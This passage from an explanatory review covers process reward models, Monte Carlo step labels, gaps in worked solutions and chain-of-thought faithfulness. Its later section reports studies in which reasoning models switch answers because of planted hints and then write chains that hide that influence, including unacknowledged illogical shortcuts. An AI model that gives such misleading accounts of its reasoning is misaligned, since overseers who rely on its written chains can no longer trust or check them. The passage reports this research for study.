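The drop to zero locates the error at step 3. Step 4 also gets zero, although its arithmetic is correct (62 × 3 = 186), because each label covers all the steps written so far. The soft label rises slightly between the correct steps 1 and 2 because the completer has fewer chances to make a mistake after step 2.

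Labelling this solution took 32 continuations and no human judgement beyond the answer key. An ORM learns from the same answer key, so the Monte Carlo method requires only additional computing time.

### What the first verifiers gained

Math-Shepherd used the mathematics model LLemma-7B as the completer, with eight continuations per step. It labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, together almost six times as many solutions as PRM800K contains, and trained a PRM on the hard labels.

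The first experiment used the new PRM as a verifier, selecting among 256 solutions that LLaMA2-70B wrote for each problem in MATH-500. Majority voting solved 39.4 percent of the problems, an ORM solved 40.4 percent, and the new PRM solved 44.5 percent.

They then used the PRM to train a reasoner, a use OpenAI had not tested in 2023. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. The ORM gave one reward at the end of a solution, while the PRM gave one after every step.

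| Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoner | GSM8K, % | MATH, % |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| After training on ORM rewards | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| After training on step rewards | 84.1 | 33.0 |
| Step rewards, with the PRM also choosing among solutions | 89.1 | 43.5 |

Training with step rewards produced accuracy about two points higher than training with outcome rewards on each dataset. On MATH, using the verifier to select among finished solutions then added 10.5 points, more than twice the gain from training. All these figures measure final-answer accuracy, so they don't show whether the reasoning improved.

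Wang and colleagues found smaller and less even gains with Google's PaLM 2 models. Their verifier improved accuracy over one trained on final answers by 0.67 percentage points on GSM8K, 4.16 on MATH and 0.92 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks graded by hidden tests. On MATH it still did slightly worse than majority voting, perhaps because it was a smaller model than the reasoner.

They also found that their verifier worked better when they scored a solution by its highest step score than by its lowest, even though one bad step can spoil a solution. They had trained the verifier on soft labels, which are low for many correct early steps because a fallible completer often fails when much work remains. A low score is therefore weak evidence of an error, while a high score, which tends to come late, is good evidence that the solution is close to a correct answer. With three 7-billion-parameter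 models, soft labels worked best with the highest score and hard labels with the lowest.

### OmegaPRM and the search for the first error

Labelling every step of a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations at eight per step. Luo, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, introduced OmegaPRM, an algorithm that requires fewer. It follows OpenAI's earlier practice of training a PRM only up to the first error in each solution, so not every step has to be tested.

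OmegaPRM finds the first error by binary search. It takes a solution with a wrong answer, cuts it at the midpoint and samples continuations from there. If at least one reaches the right answer, the first half counts as sound and the search moves to the second half. If none does, the search moves to the first half. Suppose a 16-step solution first goes wrong at step 11:

| Cut after step | Does any of 8 continuations succeed? | Where the error must be |
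|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | steps 9 to 16 |
| 12 | no | steps 9 to 12 |
| 10 | yes | steps 11 to 12 |
| 11 | no | step 11 |

Binary search over a 16-step solution takes four checks. With eight continuations per check, that makes 32 continuations, a quarter of the 128 needed to test every step. For a solution of M steps with k continuations per check, the number of continuations grows with k log₂ M instead of kM, so binary search saves more on longer solutions.

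The method is fragile, however, because it depends on every check being correct. If one continuation from step 12 happened to repair the earlier mistake, the search would move on to steps 13 to 16 and never return to step 11.

Luo and colleagues aimed for 16 pieces per solution. They divided the average solution length by 16 and stopped searching when a piece was shorter than the result, regardless of sentence or line breaks. They suspected that a process reward model does not need each step to be a complete thought.

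The algorithm also saves work by keeping its samples. Each continuation from a partial solution is itself a complete solution, and if its answer is wrong, the algorithm can search it for an error too. The stored continuations form a tree, in which solutions share a beginning and then branch. To choose which branch to search next, OmegaPRM gives each one a priority,

0.5^(1 − m) × 0.9^(l/500),

where m is the share of continuations from the branching point that succeed and l is the length of this continuation in tokens. A wrong continuation of 250 tokens has a priority of 0.87 if seven of the eight from the same point succeeded, and 0.52 if only one did. The preferred branches contain mistakes that the reasoner usually avoids, much like the "convincing wrong-answer" solutions that OpenAI had sent to its annotators. A further term favours branching points that the search has seldom visited.

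With the same compute, the team produced 200,000 labels by testing every step and 15 million with OmegaPRM, a 75-fold difference. Binary search can account for only a factor of about four on a 16-step solution, so most of the gain must come from reusing samples. But labels from one tree overlap heavily, so a verifier probably learns less from 15 million of them than from 15 million labels from separate solutions. The team trained on a random sample of 1.5 million labels.

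### How much OmegaPRM added on MATH

Luo and colleagues reported that their method raised the accuracy of a Gemini Pro model on MATH-500 from 51 to 69.4 percent. Most of that increase came from sampling 64 solutions and voting, which needs no verifier. The table shows the effect of voting separately from the effect of the verifier. A PRM weighted the votes in every row except the first two.

| Method | Gemini Pro, % | Gemma 2 27B, % |
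|---|---|---|
| One solution | about 51 | 42.3 |
| Majority voting over 64 | 67.2 | 54.7 |
| PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data | 67.2 | 57.4 |
| PRM trained on the team's own step-by-step Monte Carlo labels | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| PRM trained on OmegaPRM labels | 69.4 | 58.2 |

The OmegaPRM verifier contributed 2.2 points of Gemini Pro's 18.4-point gain, or 11 problems out of 500. It contributed 3.5 points for Gemma, a smaller Google model.

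The OmegaPRM labels also did slightly better than the human labels in PRM800K, by nine problems for Gemini Pro and five for Gemma. The comparison was not matched, because OpenAI's annotators had marked solutions by a version of GPT-4, while the OmegaPRM solutions came from the model under test. That difference can't fully explain the result, because the team's own step-by-step labels also came from Gemini, and a PRM trained on them did no better than plain voting on Gemini's solutions. The number of labels, or the way the search chose them, seems to have mattered more.

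### A chance of success is not correctness

The central objection to all these labels is that they depend on the model completing the solution as well as on the step being judged. Whether 48 + 24 is 62 has nothing to do with the completer, but how often the completer reaches 216 after reading "62" does. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) requires that a step's correctness stay the same whichever model continues from it. Monte Carlo labels fail this requirement because they can mark a wrong step as correct when the completer recovers from the error, and a correct step as wrong when the completer makes a later mistake.

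A wrong step can be labeled correct when the completer corrects the error later. Suppose one of the eight continuations from step 3 reads "Checking the sum, 48 + 24 is 72, so she takes 216 dollars". The soft label rises only to 0.125, but the hard label changes from 0 to 1, so "48 + 24 = 62" enters the training data as a correct step.

Sampling more continuations makes this worse. If the completer recovers from a certain wrong step with probability p, the chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 is

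1 − (1 − p)^N.

A hard label marks a step as correct if at least one sampled continuation reaches the right answer. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 5 percent chance of doing so, the step passes 19 percent of the time with four continuations, 34 percent with eight and 96 percent with 64. Math-Shepherd compared its labels with 160 hand-annotated steps. With four continuations, 86 percent of the hard labels were right, and the figure fell as the number of continuations grew because more wrong steps passed. The soft label, which is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, doesn't have this problem, but more samples only make it a more exact estimate of the chance of reaching that answer.

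A correct step gets a bad label when the completer can't solve the rest of the problem. For example, when finding the remainder of 7^100 divided by 13, a solution might correctly note that 7^100 leaves the same remainder as 7^4. If the completer then miscalculates 7^4 in all eight continuations, the step gets a zero under either rule. Sampling more continuations makes this error less likely with the hard label, which needs only one success, but it also makes a wrong step more likely to get a good label.

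Errors that cancel out also go unpenalized. In the chain 48, 26, 72 from the original clip problem, the last step gets a full label because it contains the right answer, regardless of how the reasoner reached it. A step that jumps from "48 clips in April" to "72 altogether" also gets a full label, because omitting a step doesn't lower the label.

Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, point out that the chance of success is well suited to search, where a system has to decide which partial solution to extend. A correct step is a poor choice there if it is unlikely to lead to a solution, and the system needs to account for the limits of the model that will continue from it. The problem arises when developers train on this quantity and then treat the scores as judgments of whether the reasoning is correct.

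### How often the labels are wrong

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, studied when estimated labels place the first error too early or too late. They took 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first error, had four models label the steps using eight continuations per step, and measured how often each model could solve the question from scratch. Labels that placed the error too early were mostly on questions the model rarely solved. For a strong Qwen model, labels that placed it too late were concentrated on questions it usually solved, where it could correct the mistake. For a weaker Llama model, the late labels were spread more evenly across questions.

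A stronger completer does not necessarily produce better labels. Xie and colleagues tested seven Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on human-labelled steps from PRM800K. The models' hard labels matched the human labels 61 to 67 percent of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter model, at 63 percent, did worse than the smallest. All seven were far below Math-Shepherd's 86 percent, which came from a small sample. PRM800K is also an unusually hard test because OpenAI filled it with wrong solutions that looked right.

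Both teams tried to repair the labels. Xie and colleagues had another model read each successful continuation and discard it if it succeeded by correcting the step being labelled. In the example above, this would return the hard label of step 3 to zero. Agreement with the human labels rose by 1 to 10 percentage points, to 71 percent at best. The check can't fix the label of a correct step from which the completer failed to reach the right answer, because a failed continuation doesn't show whether the earlier step was to blame. For those cases they trained a PRM, replaced the labels that differed greatly from its scores with those scores, and trained again.

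Without using a second model, Ding and colleagues corrected for question difficulty by dividing a step's soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole question, capping the result at 1. If two of eight continuations from a step succeed on a question that the completer solves a quarter of the time, the label becomes 0.25 / 0.25 = 1, because the step has not lowered the completer's chances. If the completer always solves the question, the label stays at 0.25, which suggests the step may be wrong. They applied this correction near the apparent first error, where the labels were least precise, and used hard labels for earlier steps. With a 1.5-billion-parameter completer and about 6 percent of the usual computation, they trained a PRM that located errors about as well as one trained on PRM800K.

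### Monte Carlo, model and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues first set out to build a PRM by scaling up the Math-Shepherd method, starting from about 500,000 problems with known answers. The results disappointed them, and they then compared sources of labels. They labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once by Monte Carlo estimation and once by asking a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge each step. They trained PRMs on both sets of labels, on Math-Shepherd's data and on PRM800K, all from the same 7-billion-parameter starting model.

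They measured each PRM's best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven test sets, and its ability to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. The second measure was an F1 score, which is high only if the PRM does well on both flawed and correct solutions.

| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8, % | Finding errors, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
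| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Majority voting scored 66.2 percent on the same best-of-8 test, so none of the four verifiers was worth using for that purpose. In the last three rows, the label sources rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Their best-of-8 scores differ by about a point, but the verifier trained on human labels scored 16 points higher at finding errors than the one trained on Monte Carlo labels, with less than a third as many training samples. Only the Monte Carlo and model-judge verifiers were trained on matched data, because the human labels belong to different problems and solutions.

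The detailed results fit the objection that a completer can fail to reach the right answer even from a correct step. The PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels was the best of the four at finding errors on grade-school problems. On olympiad problems, however, it accepted only 41 percent of the correct solutions, compared with 97 percent for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. A completer that often fails on hard problems labels many correct steps as wrong, and a PRM trained on those labels learns to do the same.

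To fix this, the team kept a solution only when the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on where the error was. The filter kept about 40 percent of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on them found errors far better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. The filter probably works because the two sources fail for different reasons. When a completer recovers from a wrong step by luck, that doesn't affect how the judge reads the step, so the two are unlikely to mark the same wrong location.

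The drawback is that a large model now replaces the human annotator. Ding and colleagues describe this as passing a large model's ability to find errors on to a smaller one. That description must be incomplete, because the 7-billion-parameter PRM that the Qwen team finally released scored 73.5 at finding errors, while the judge that had filtered its training data scored 61.2.

Filtering also affects the choice between soft and hard labels. Luo and colleagues had found that soft labels gave 70.1 percent accuracy in classifying steps, against 63.3 percent for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference before filtering but a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. They argue that a soft label of 0.6 on a fully correct step makes right and wrong steps harder to distinguish, and that eight continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success is one half, an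 estimate from eight samples is typically off by about 0.18. When they required more than one successful continuation to count a step as correct, results got worse with each increase in the threshold. The two teams used different data and tests, so the disagreement is unresolved. Soft labels are the natural choice for predicting success, though hard labels come closer to judging whether the step itself is correct.

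### Why best-of-N can flatter a verifier

Best-of-N counts the chosen solution as correct if its final answer is right, even if its reasoning is wrong. Suppose one candidate solution to the price problem contains errors that cancel out and reaches the correct answer, 216, while another is sound until a slip in the last line gives 226. A PRM that catches the errors in both solutions gives both a low score and may choose either. A PRM that misses the cancelling errors chooses 216, so it can score higher on best-of-N even though it is worse at judging steps.

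When the Qwen team checked solutions with correct final answers by hand, the share with flawed reasoning rose with problem difficulty. The team then collected 521 solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning and tested whether process reward models (PRMs) could find the mistake. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found it 3.8 percent of the time on average across four test sets, compared with 38.2 percent for one trained on PRM800K and 53.9 percent for the team's released PRM of the same size.

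They also found that four publicly released PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's own, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions. The final step usually states the answer, so when solutions are ranked by their lowest step score or by the product of their step scores, such a PRM behaves much like an ORM. Monte Carlo training encourages this because the label on a step that states the answer in effect records whether the answer is correct.

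The evidence for the earlier methods has the same weakness. Math-Shepherd's selection results and OmegaPRM's gains on MATH are both based on final-answer accuracy. They show that Monte Carlo labels can help a system choose right answers, which is useful, but they are poor evidence that the verifiers could tell good steps from bad ones.

### The need for known answers

Every method that counts successful continuations needs a known answer to check them against. Luo and colleagues list this requirement among OmegaPRM's limitations, and later fixes do not remove it. A model judge can label steps without a known answer, but the Qwen team's filter still needs one because it also relies on Monte Carlo estimates. Formal proof tools can check some mathematical steps directly, but only after someone translates the reasoning into a formal language.

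The completer must also solve the problem some of the time. Luo and colleagues ran their model 32 times on each training question and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong, since their labels would be too noisy. This removes the problems that are too hard for the model, where a verifier that could assess the steps would be most valuable.

In some other fields, developers can replace the answer key with another automatic test. Zheng and colleagues describe systems that label the steps of computer programs by running the code, and systems that label parts of a translation with automatic quality measures. These labels are only as good as the test. The long-range forecasts and policy questions that concerned Ought have no such test, or none that gives a result in time to be used for training.

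## Why written reasoning leaves out steps

Neither outcome labels nor step labels deal well with steps the reasoner leaves out. Models may omit these steps because they learned to do so from people.

### Imitating what people leave unsaid

*RATIONALYST* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a passage about Harry Potter, who uses magic outside school and is then punished. The passage leaves out the step that links the two events, that people who break rules get punished, because any reader can supply it. Pretraining trains a model to predict what the author wrote next, which here is the punishment. If 95 of 100 such passages skip the linking step, a model that fits this text well will give a sentence stating it a probability of about 5 percent, even if the model could state it when asked.

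Worked mathematics has the same kind of gap. Jiang and colleagues identify an unstated rationale between "In May she sells 24 clips" and "48 + 24 = 72", namely that it is now time to add the two months together. By that standard, even the full three-line solution to the clip problem leaves something out. They argue that these gaps can lead to bad conclusions, as when a model concludes that theft is praiseworthy because it supports the thief's family.

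The paper argues that models skip steps because their training text leaves rules unstated, but its experiments do not isolate this cause. Doing so would require training two models on the same text, with the unstated rules written into one copy, and comparing how often each skips steps. The experiments instead test a rationale model, which writes the missing statements to guide another model. An improvement there shows that the statements are useful, but not why the reasoner left them out.

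Evidence from web text suggests that people omit the obvious. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term reporting bias for the mismatch between how common things are and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Phrases such as "my eyes" or "her eye" appeared 18.5 million times, and similar phrases with "spleen" appeared 47,000 times. They attributed the mismatch partly to people's interest in unusual events and partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, the principle that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

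Some of the knowledge that people leave unsaid is essential for reasoning. Gordon and Van Durme's examples include the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A usually causes C, and the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. Readers can still infer some of this unsaid knowledge from text. For example, "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Van Durme later co-wrote *RATIONALYST*, a paper on recovering unstated reasons from ordinary text.

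Word counts don't show that a language model lacks the knowledge that text leaves out, and studies of models disagree. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked language models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found the opposite for models that combine images and text. Someone posting a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people in it. In one web collection of captioned images, only an estimated 0.1 percent of captions used spatial language that described something visible in the picture. Open-source models scored an average of 54 points below people in tests of spatial relations, time, counting and negation. Increasing model size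 and data did not produce these skills by default, but asking annotators for the missing information helped.

The two results may differ because a banana's usual colour is a single fact that some documents state, while the number and position of objects change with every picture. Neither study examined reasoning chains. The colour result weakens the claim that models fail to learn what people leave unsaid, but a model can learn a rule and still leave it out, as the writers it imitates do.

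### Gaps in worked solutions

Developers also fine-tune reasoners on worked solutions, which have gaps of their own. *Mind the Gap* describes these gaps as "thought leaps" and tests their effect on training. *Mind the Gap* (2025) writes the question as s₀ and the steps of a solution as s₁ to sₙ, and defines a function V that is true for two neighbouring steps if the move between them is sufficiently detailed and logically sound. A solution that reaches its answer contains a thought leap wherever

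V(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) = False.

The missing steps are those that, once inserted, make V true for every pair of neighbouring steps. This definition doesn't specify how much detail is enough, so in practice a person or a trained model has to judge.

One example problem is to find how many throws of two eight-sided dice guarantee a repeated total. The original solution gives the range of totals as 2 to 16, then the answer as 15 + 1 = 16 throws. It omits the step of counting the possible totals, 16 − 2 + 1 = 15, and a reader who just subtracts 2 from 16 would expect 14.

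To measure the harm from missing steps, the researchers took MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 problems and solutions derived from GSM8K and MATH, and randomly removed one, two or three intermediate lines from each solution that had enough of them. In another version, they kept only the final line. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on each version for 200 updates and tested it on GSM8K every ten updates.

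| Lines removed from each solution | Accuracy after 200 updates, % | Best accuracy at any test, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| One | 62.8 | 66.6 |
| Two | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| Three | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| All but the last | 13.7 | 17.7 |

The paper reports that severe gaps lowered accuracy by up to 27.83 percentage points, which is the difference after 200 updates between removing no lines and removing three. The size of the drop depends on when it is measured, because accuracy with three lines removed swung widely between tests. The drop is 22 points when each model is compared at its best and 41 points when they are compared ten updates before the end.

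Random deletion is probably more harmful than the gaps in real solutions. A textbook author leaves out steps that seem easy, but random deletion can remove the hardest one, and removing three lines from a grade-school solution may leave little besides the answer. The experiment also measured only accuracy, so it shows that training on solutions with gaps makes a reasoner less accurate, but not that the reasoner then leaves more steps out of its own chains.

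### Repairing the gaps with CoT-Bridge

The same researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, CoT-Bridge, to find thought leaps and write the missing steps. They took solutions with at least six steps and removed one to three steps from most of them, but never the last step. They left about a fifth intact so that the model would also learn when to add nothing. This produced 588,000 training examples.

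In held-out solutions, CoT-Bridge found 78 percent of the places where the researchers had removed a step, and 78 percent of the places it flagged were correct by that standard. A general Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, given instructions but no extra training, scored 34 percent on both measures, so finding gaps seems to require training on the task as well as general ability.

The researchers then used CoT-Bridge to repair MetaMathQA and NuminaMath, a collection of 859,000 solutions from exams, competitions and online communities. It added nearly two passages per solution on average. That average may overstate the number of gaps, because four-fifths of the solutions CoT-Bridge was trained on contained a gap.

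Llama-3.1-8B gained most from the repairs. Its average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 43.87 percent after training on the original NuminaMath and 49.74 percent after training on the version repaired by CoT-Bridge, a gain of 5.87 points. With repairs by the prompted 72-billion-parameter model, the gain was 4.54 points. Much of the gain from CoT-Bridge came from a competition test with only 40 problems, and without that test the average gain was 3.9 points.

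Extra text might help a reasoner wherever it appears, so the researchers also trained a variant that writes steps at randomly chosen positions. The table shows average accuracy for the other three combinations of reasoner and training data.

| Reasoner and training data | Original, % | CoT-Bridge, % | Random positions, % | Prompted 72B model, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MetaMathQA | 33.09 | 34.44 | 33.06 | 31.11 |
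| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MetaMathQA | 42.55 | 45.91 | 44.37 | 44.82 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 52.87 | 56.26 | 53.51 | 54.37 |

Adding steps at random positions helped less than CoT-Bridge in every row. With Qwen on NuminaMath, it lowered accuracy on three of the six tests, by as much as 3.7 points. But on MetaMathQA it gave Qwen more than half the gain that CoT-Bridge did, so part of the benefit seems to come from extra explanation anywhere in the solution. The 72-billion-parameter model's loss in the first row came entirely from the 40-problem test, and its average on the other five tests rose slightly.

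Another of the paper's experiments gives a reason to be cautious about differences of a point or two. When the researchers removed only the closing steps that CoT-Bridge had added to NuminaMath, about 2 percent of its additions, Qwen's average fell by 3.0 points. Removing the middle steps, which made up 56 percent, lowered it only slightly more, by 3.4 points. Either closing steps are unusually valuable, or two training runs on almost the same data can differ by about 3 points.

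A verifier can score a missing step once a model has written it. The researchers scored the additions to NuminaMath with a process reward model (PRM) from the Qwen team. About 84 percent of the steps from CoT-Bridge scored at least 0.9, compared with 53 percent of those from the 72-billion-parameter model. These scores may favour CoT-Bridge because its developers built it from a related Qwen mathematics model. The researchers acknowledge that some inserted steps may be wrong, and they did not test the method on large reasoners.

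### When a written step helps

The deletion experiment shows that missing steps do harm on average, but a reasoner doesn't need every step. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue in *Why think step by step?* that intermediate steps help when the training text covers a subject in overlapping pieces. For example, an encyclopedia's page on France names its capital and the page on Paris describes the city's climate, but few pages describe the climate of "France's capital". A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can connect two facts it has often seen, instead of guessing at a pair it has rarely seen together.

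Here is an invented example with three variables. A is heavy snow in the mountains, B is a high river in spring and C is a suspended ferry service. Weather reports mention A and B together, and transport reports mention B and C, but no document mentions both A and C. If snow affects the ferry only through the river, then

P(C | A) = P(C | B) P(B | A) + P(C | not B) P(not B | A).

Suppose the river is high after 80 percent of snowy winters, and the ferry stops in 90 percent of springs with a high river and 10 percent of the others. The chance that the ferry stops after a snowy winter is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the ferry stops in 30 percent of all springs, a model that never learned the link between snow and ferries may answer 0.30. Writing down the state of the river first lets the model use the links it did learn, between snow and the river and between the river and the ferry.

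Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for a chain of variables in which the model sees only neighbouring pairs. Their training objective pulls every estimate slightly towards a uniform guess, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no variable. When two variables never appear together, no data counteract this pull, so the direct estimate is exactly 0.5. An estimate that goes through the intermediate variables is a mixture of the true value and the uniform guess, so it is always closer to the truth on average. In the ferry example, if each learned link gives the true value a weight of 0.9, the step-by-step estimate is 0.81 × 0.74 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.69. Its error is 0.05, compared with 0.24 for the direct estimate.

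They also trained small language models on artificial data from ten networks of 100 yes-or-no variables each. Each training sample showed a few variables, and the researchers kept certain strongly related pairs from appearing together. They then asked the models to predict one member of such a pair from the other. When the samples had shown variables that directly influenced one another, writing out intermediate variables made the predictions much more accurate, whether the researchers or the model chose them. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help.

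Intermediate steps made little difference in two other cases. If a pair of variables had often appeared together in training, direct prediction was already almost exact. If the samples grouped variables that had little influence on each other, the model never learned reliable links to chain together. Steps did help models trained on related variables, but about 30 percent of the chains these models wrote left out at least one step needed to link the pair. Their predictions were still about as accurate as when the researchers supplied all the needed steps.

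This suggests that leaving out a step is more likely to matter when an inference's premise and conclusion rarely appear together in ordinary text, because the model then depends on the missing step. Rule-breaking and punishment often appear together, so a model can probably get from one to the other without stating the rule. The experiments used simple artificial worlds, however, and Prystawski and colleagues say the findings apply best to models that reason without worked examples in the prompt.

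### Skipping steps as a skill

Human experts skip steps because they no longer need to write them. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can learn to do the same. They used three tasks in which every step was well defined: solving algebra problems written with unfamiliar symbols, adding long numbers, and working out which way someone faces after a list of turns.

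Their method had four stages:

1. They trained a reasoner on full solutions, with an instruction such as "Solve it in 4 steps".
2. They asked it to solve the same problems in one or two fewer steps and kept only the shorter solutions with right answers.
3. They mixed these with the full solutions, trained the reasoner again and repeated the cycle five times.
4. They trained a final model on the mixture without saying how many steps to use.

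At first, only 8 percent of the reasoner's answers on the algebra task were right when the researchers asked it to leave out one step. Over the five rounds, it learned to write correct shortened solutions for more than 90 percent of the problems. On the other two tasks, the reasoner did not learn to shorten its own solutions, so the researchers first had to supply examples of shortened ones.

The table compares training on full solutions only with training on the final mixture. The test problems were much longer than any in the training data.

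| Reasoner | Task | Accuracy, full solutions, % | Accuracy, mixture, % | Average steps, full solutions | Average steps, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Algebra | 7.9 | 8.1 | 11.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Addition | 0.0 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | Turns | 42.0 | 51.8 | 19.4 | 19.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | Algebra | 4.1 | 11.1 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | Addition | 5.4 | 15.0 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
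| Phi-3-mini | Turns | 62.7 | 73.9 | 24.9 | 23.8 |

Accuracy rose in every row but stayed low on algebra and addition. On problems as long as those in training, the reasoners used fewer steps with almost no loss of accuracy. Training longer on the full solutions did not produce the same gains and sometimes made results worse, so extra training time alone does not explain the gains.

A model can also skip steps because it is failing. When Llama 2 had been trained only on full algebra solutions, it wrote chains that were too short for unfamiliar problems, and the omissions lowered its accuracy. Its shortened answers became more reliable as the training rounds continued. A missing step can therefore be a sign of either skill or failure, depending on whether the model can reach the next step correctly without writing it out.

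This also helps reconcile the result with *Mind the Gap*, which deleted lines at random and trained on the shortened solutions alone. Liu and colleagues kept the full solutions in the training data and added only shortened ones that the reasoner itself had completed correctly. Those examples taught it to skip steps that it could already skip at least some of the time.

Developers now shorten reasoning on purpose. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) describes a method that finds points where a reasoning model keeps working although it already has enough to support its answer. The method generates shorter, correct continuations and trains the model to prefer them. Some frontier models now solve hard problems with no written steps. Skipping steps can make reasoning more efficient, but it can also be a problem for process supervision because a verifier has fewer lines to check.

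### Omitted steps and unfaithful chains

A chain is unfaithful if it hides what drove the answer, so a chain can omit a step and still be faithful. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with the remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. A model changes its answer to B because of the remark, then writes an argument for B that never mentions the professor. Each line may follow from the one before, so the argument has no thought leap, but it gives a false account of why the model chose B. The chain that jumps from 48 clips to 72 may still be faithful if the model worked out the missing 24 internally.

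*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the written chain. The paper adds that even when the answer depends on the chain, the chain can leave out important information from the prompt.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often models conceal such influences by adding misleading or suggestive hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and testing 12 reasoning models with publicly available parameters. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the reasoning chain acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model family and training method than on size. These rates are approximate, because three automatic ways of judging the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage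 points apart.

A chain that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that a short text can't describe everything that happens inside a network. When they replaced chains that did not mention the hint with an ellipsis, more than 20 percent of the answers changed in many settings. This suggests that those chains had contributed to the answer even though they left out one of its causes.

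They also tested whether a hint would appear if a model wrote more chains. If n sampled chains switch to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one mention is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With the professor's opinion as the hint, this chance rose to nearly 0.9 for one small Gemma model at k = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. With hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness and the lack of one as a sign of genuine unfaithfulness.

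The rise is less reassuring for anyone who reads only one chain. If a model mentioned the professor in 13 percent of its chains, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples would be 1 − 0.87^16 = 0.89, but a single chain would still leave out the influence 87 percent of the time.

Some chains contain a clearly illogical step that is not acknowledged. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls these "unfaithful illogical shortcuts". When the researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet its own solutions in a separate conversation, it flagged an illogical step in all 13 solutions where people had confirmed such a shortcut. The researchers took this as a sign that the model knew the reasoning was bad. But it also flagged 40 solutions without a confirmed shortcut, so the evidence is weak.

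The two problems need different remedies. CoT-Bridge or a rationale model can fill in an omitted step because the surrounding lines indicate what is missing. An argument that leaves out the professor may have no visible gap, and a step verifier that checks only whether each line is true and follows from the others would pass it.

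## Learning unstated rationales from ordinary text, 2022 to 2026

A model can write candidate rationales for the reasoning that a text leaves unstated, and each one can be tested against the text that follows. A good rationale should make that text easier to predict. This test needs no human step labels and can use any document.

### Rationales that lead to a known answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used an early version of the test, in which "what follows" was the answer to a question. Their rationales were whole reasoning chains. They worked with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and repeated four stages:

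1. They showed the model a few worked examples and asked it to write a rationale and an answer for each training question.
2. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer.
3. Where the model had failed, they gave it the right answer as a hint and asked it for a rationale again.
4. They removed the hints, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on everything they had kept, and started again with the new model.

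The hints matter because the model otherwise learns nothing from questions it can't yet answer. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the method reached 72.5 percent. When fine-tuned to answer without rationales, GPT-J reached 60.0 percent and a GPT-3 model 30 times larger reached 73.0 percent. On GSM8K, the method scored 10.7 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for direct answers.

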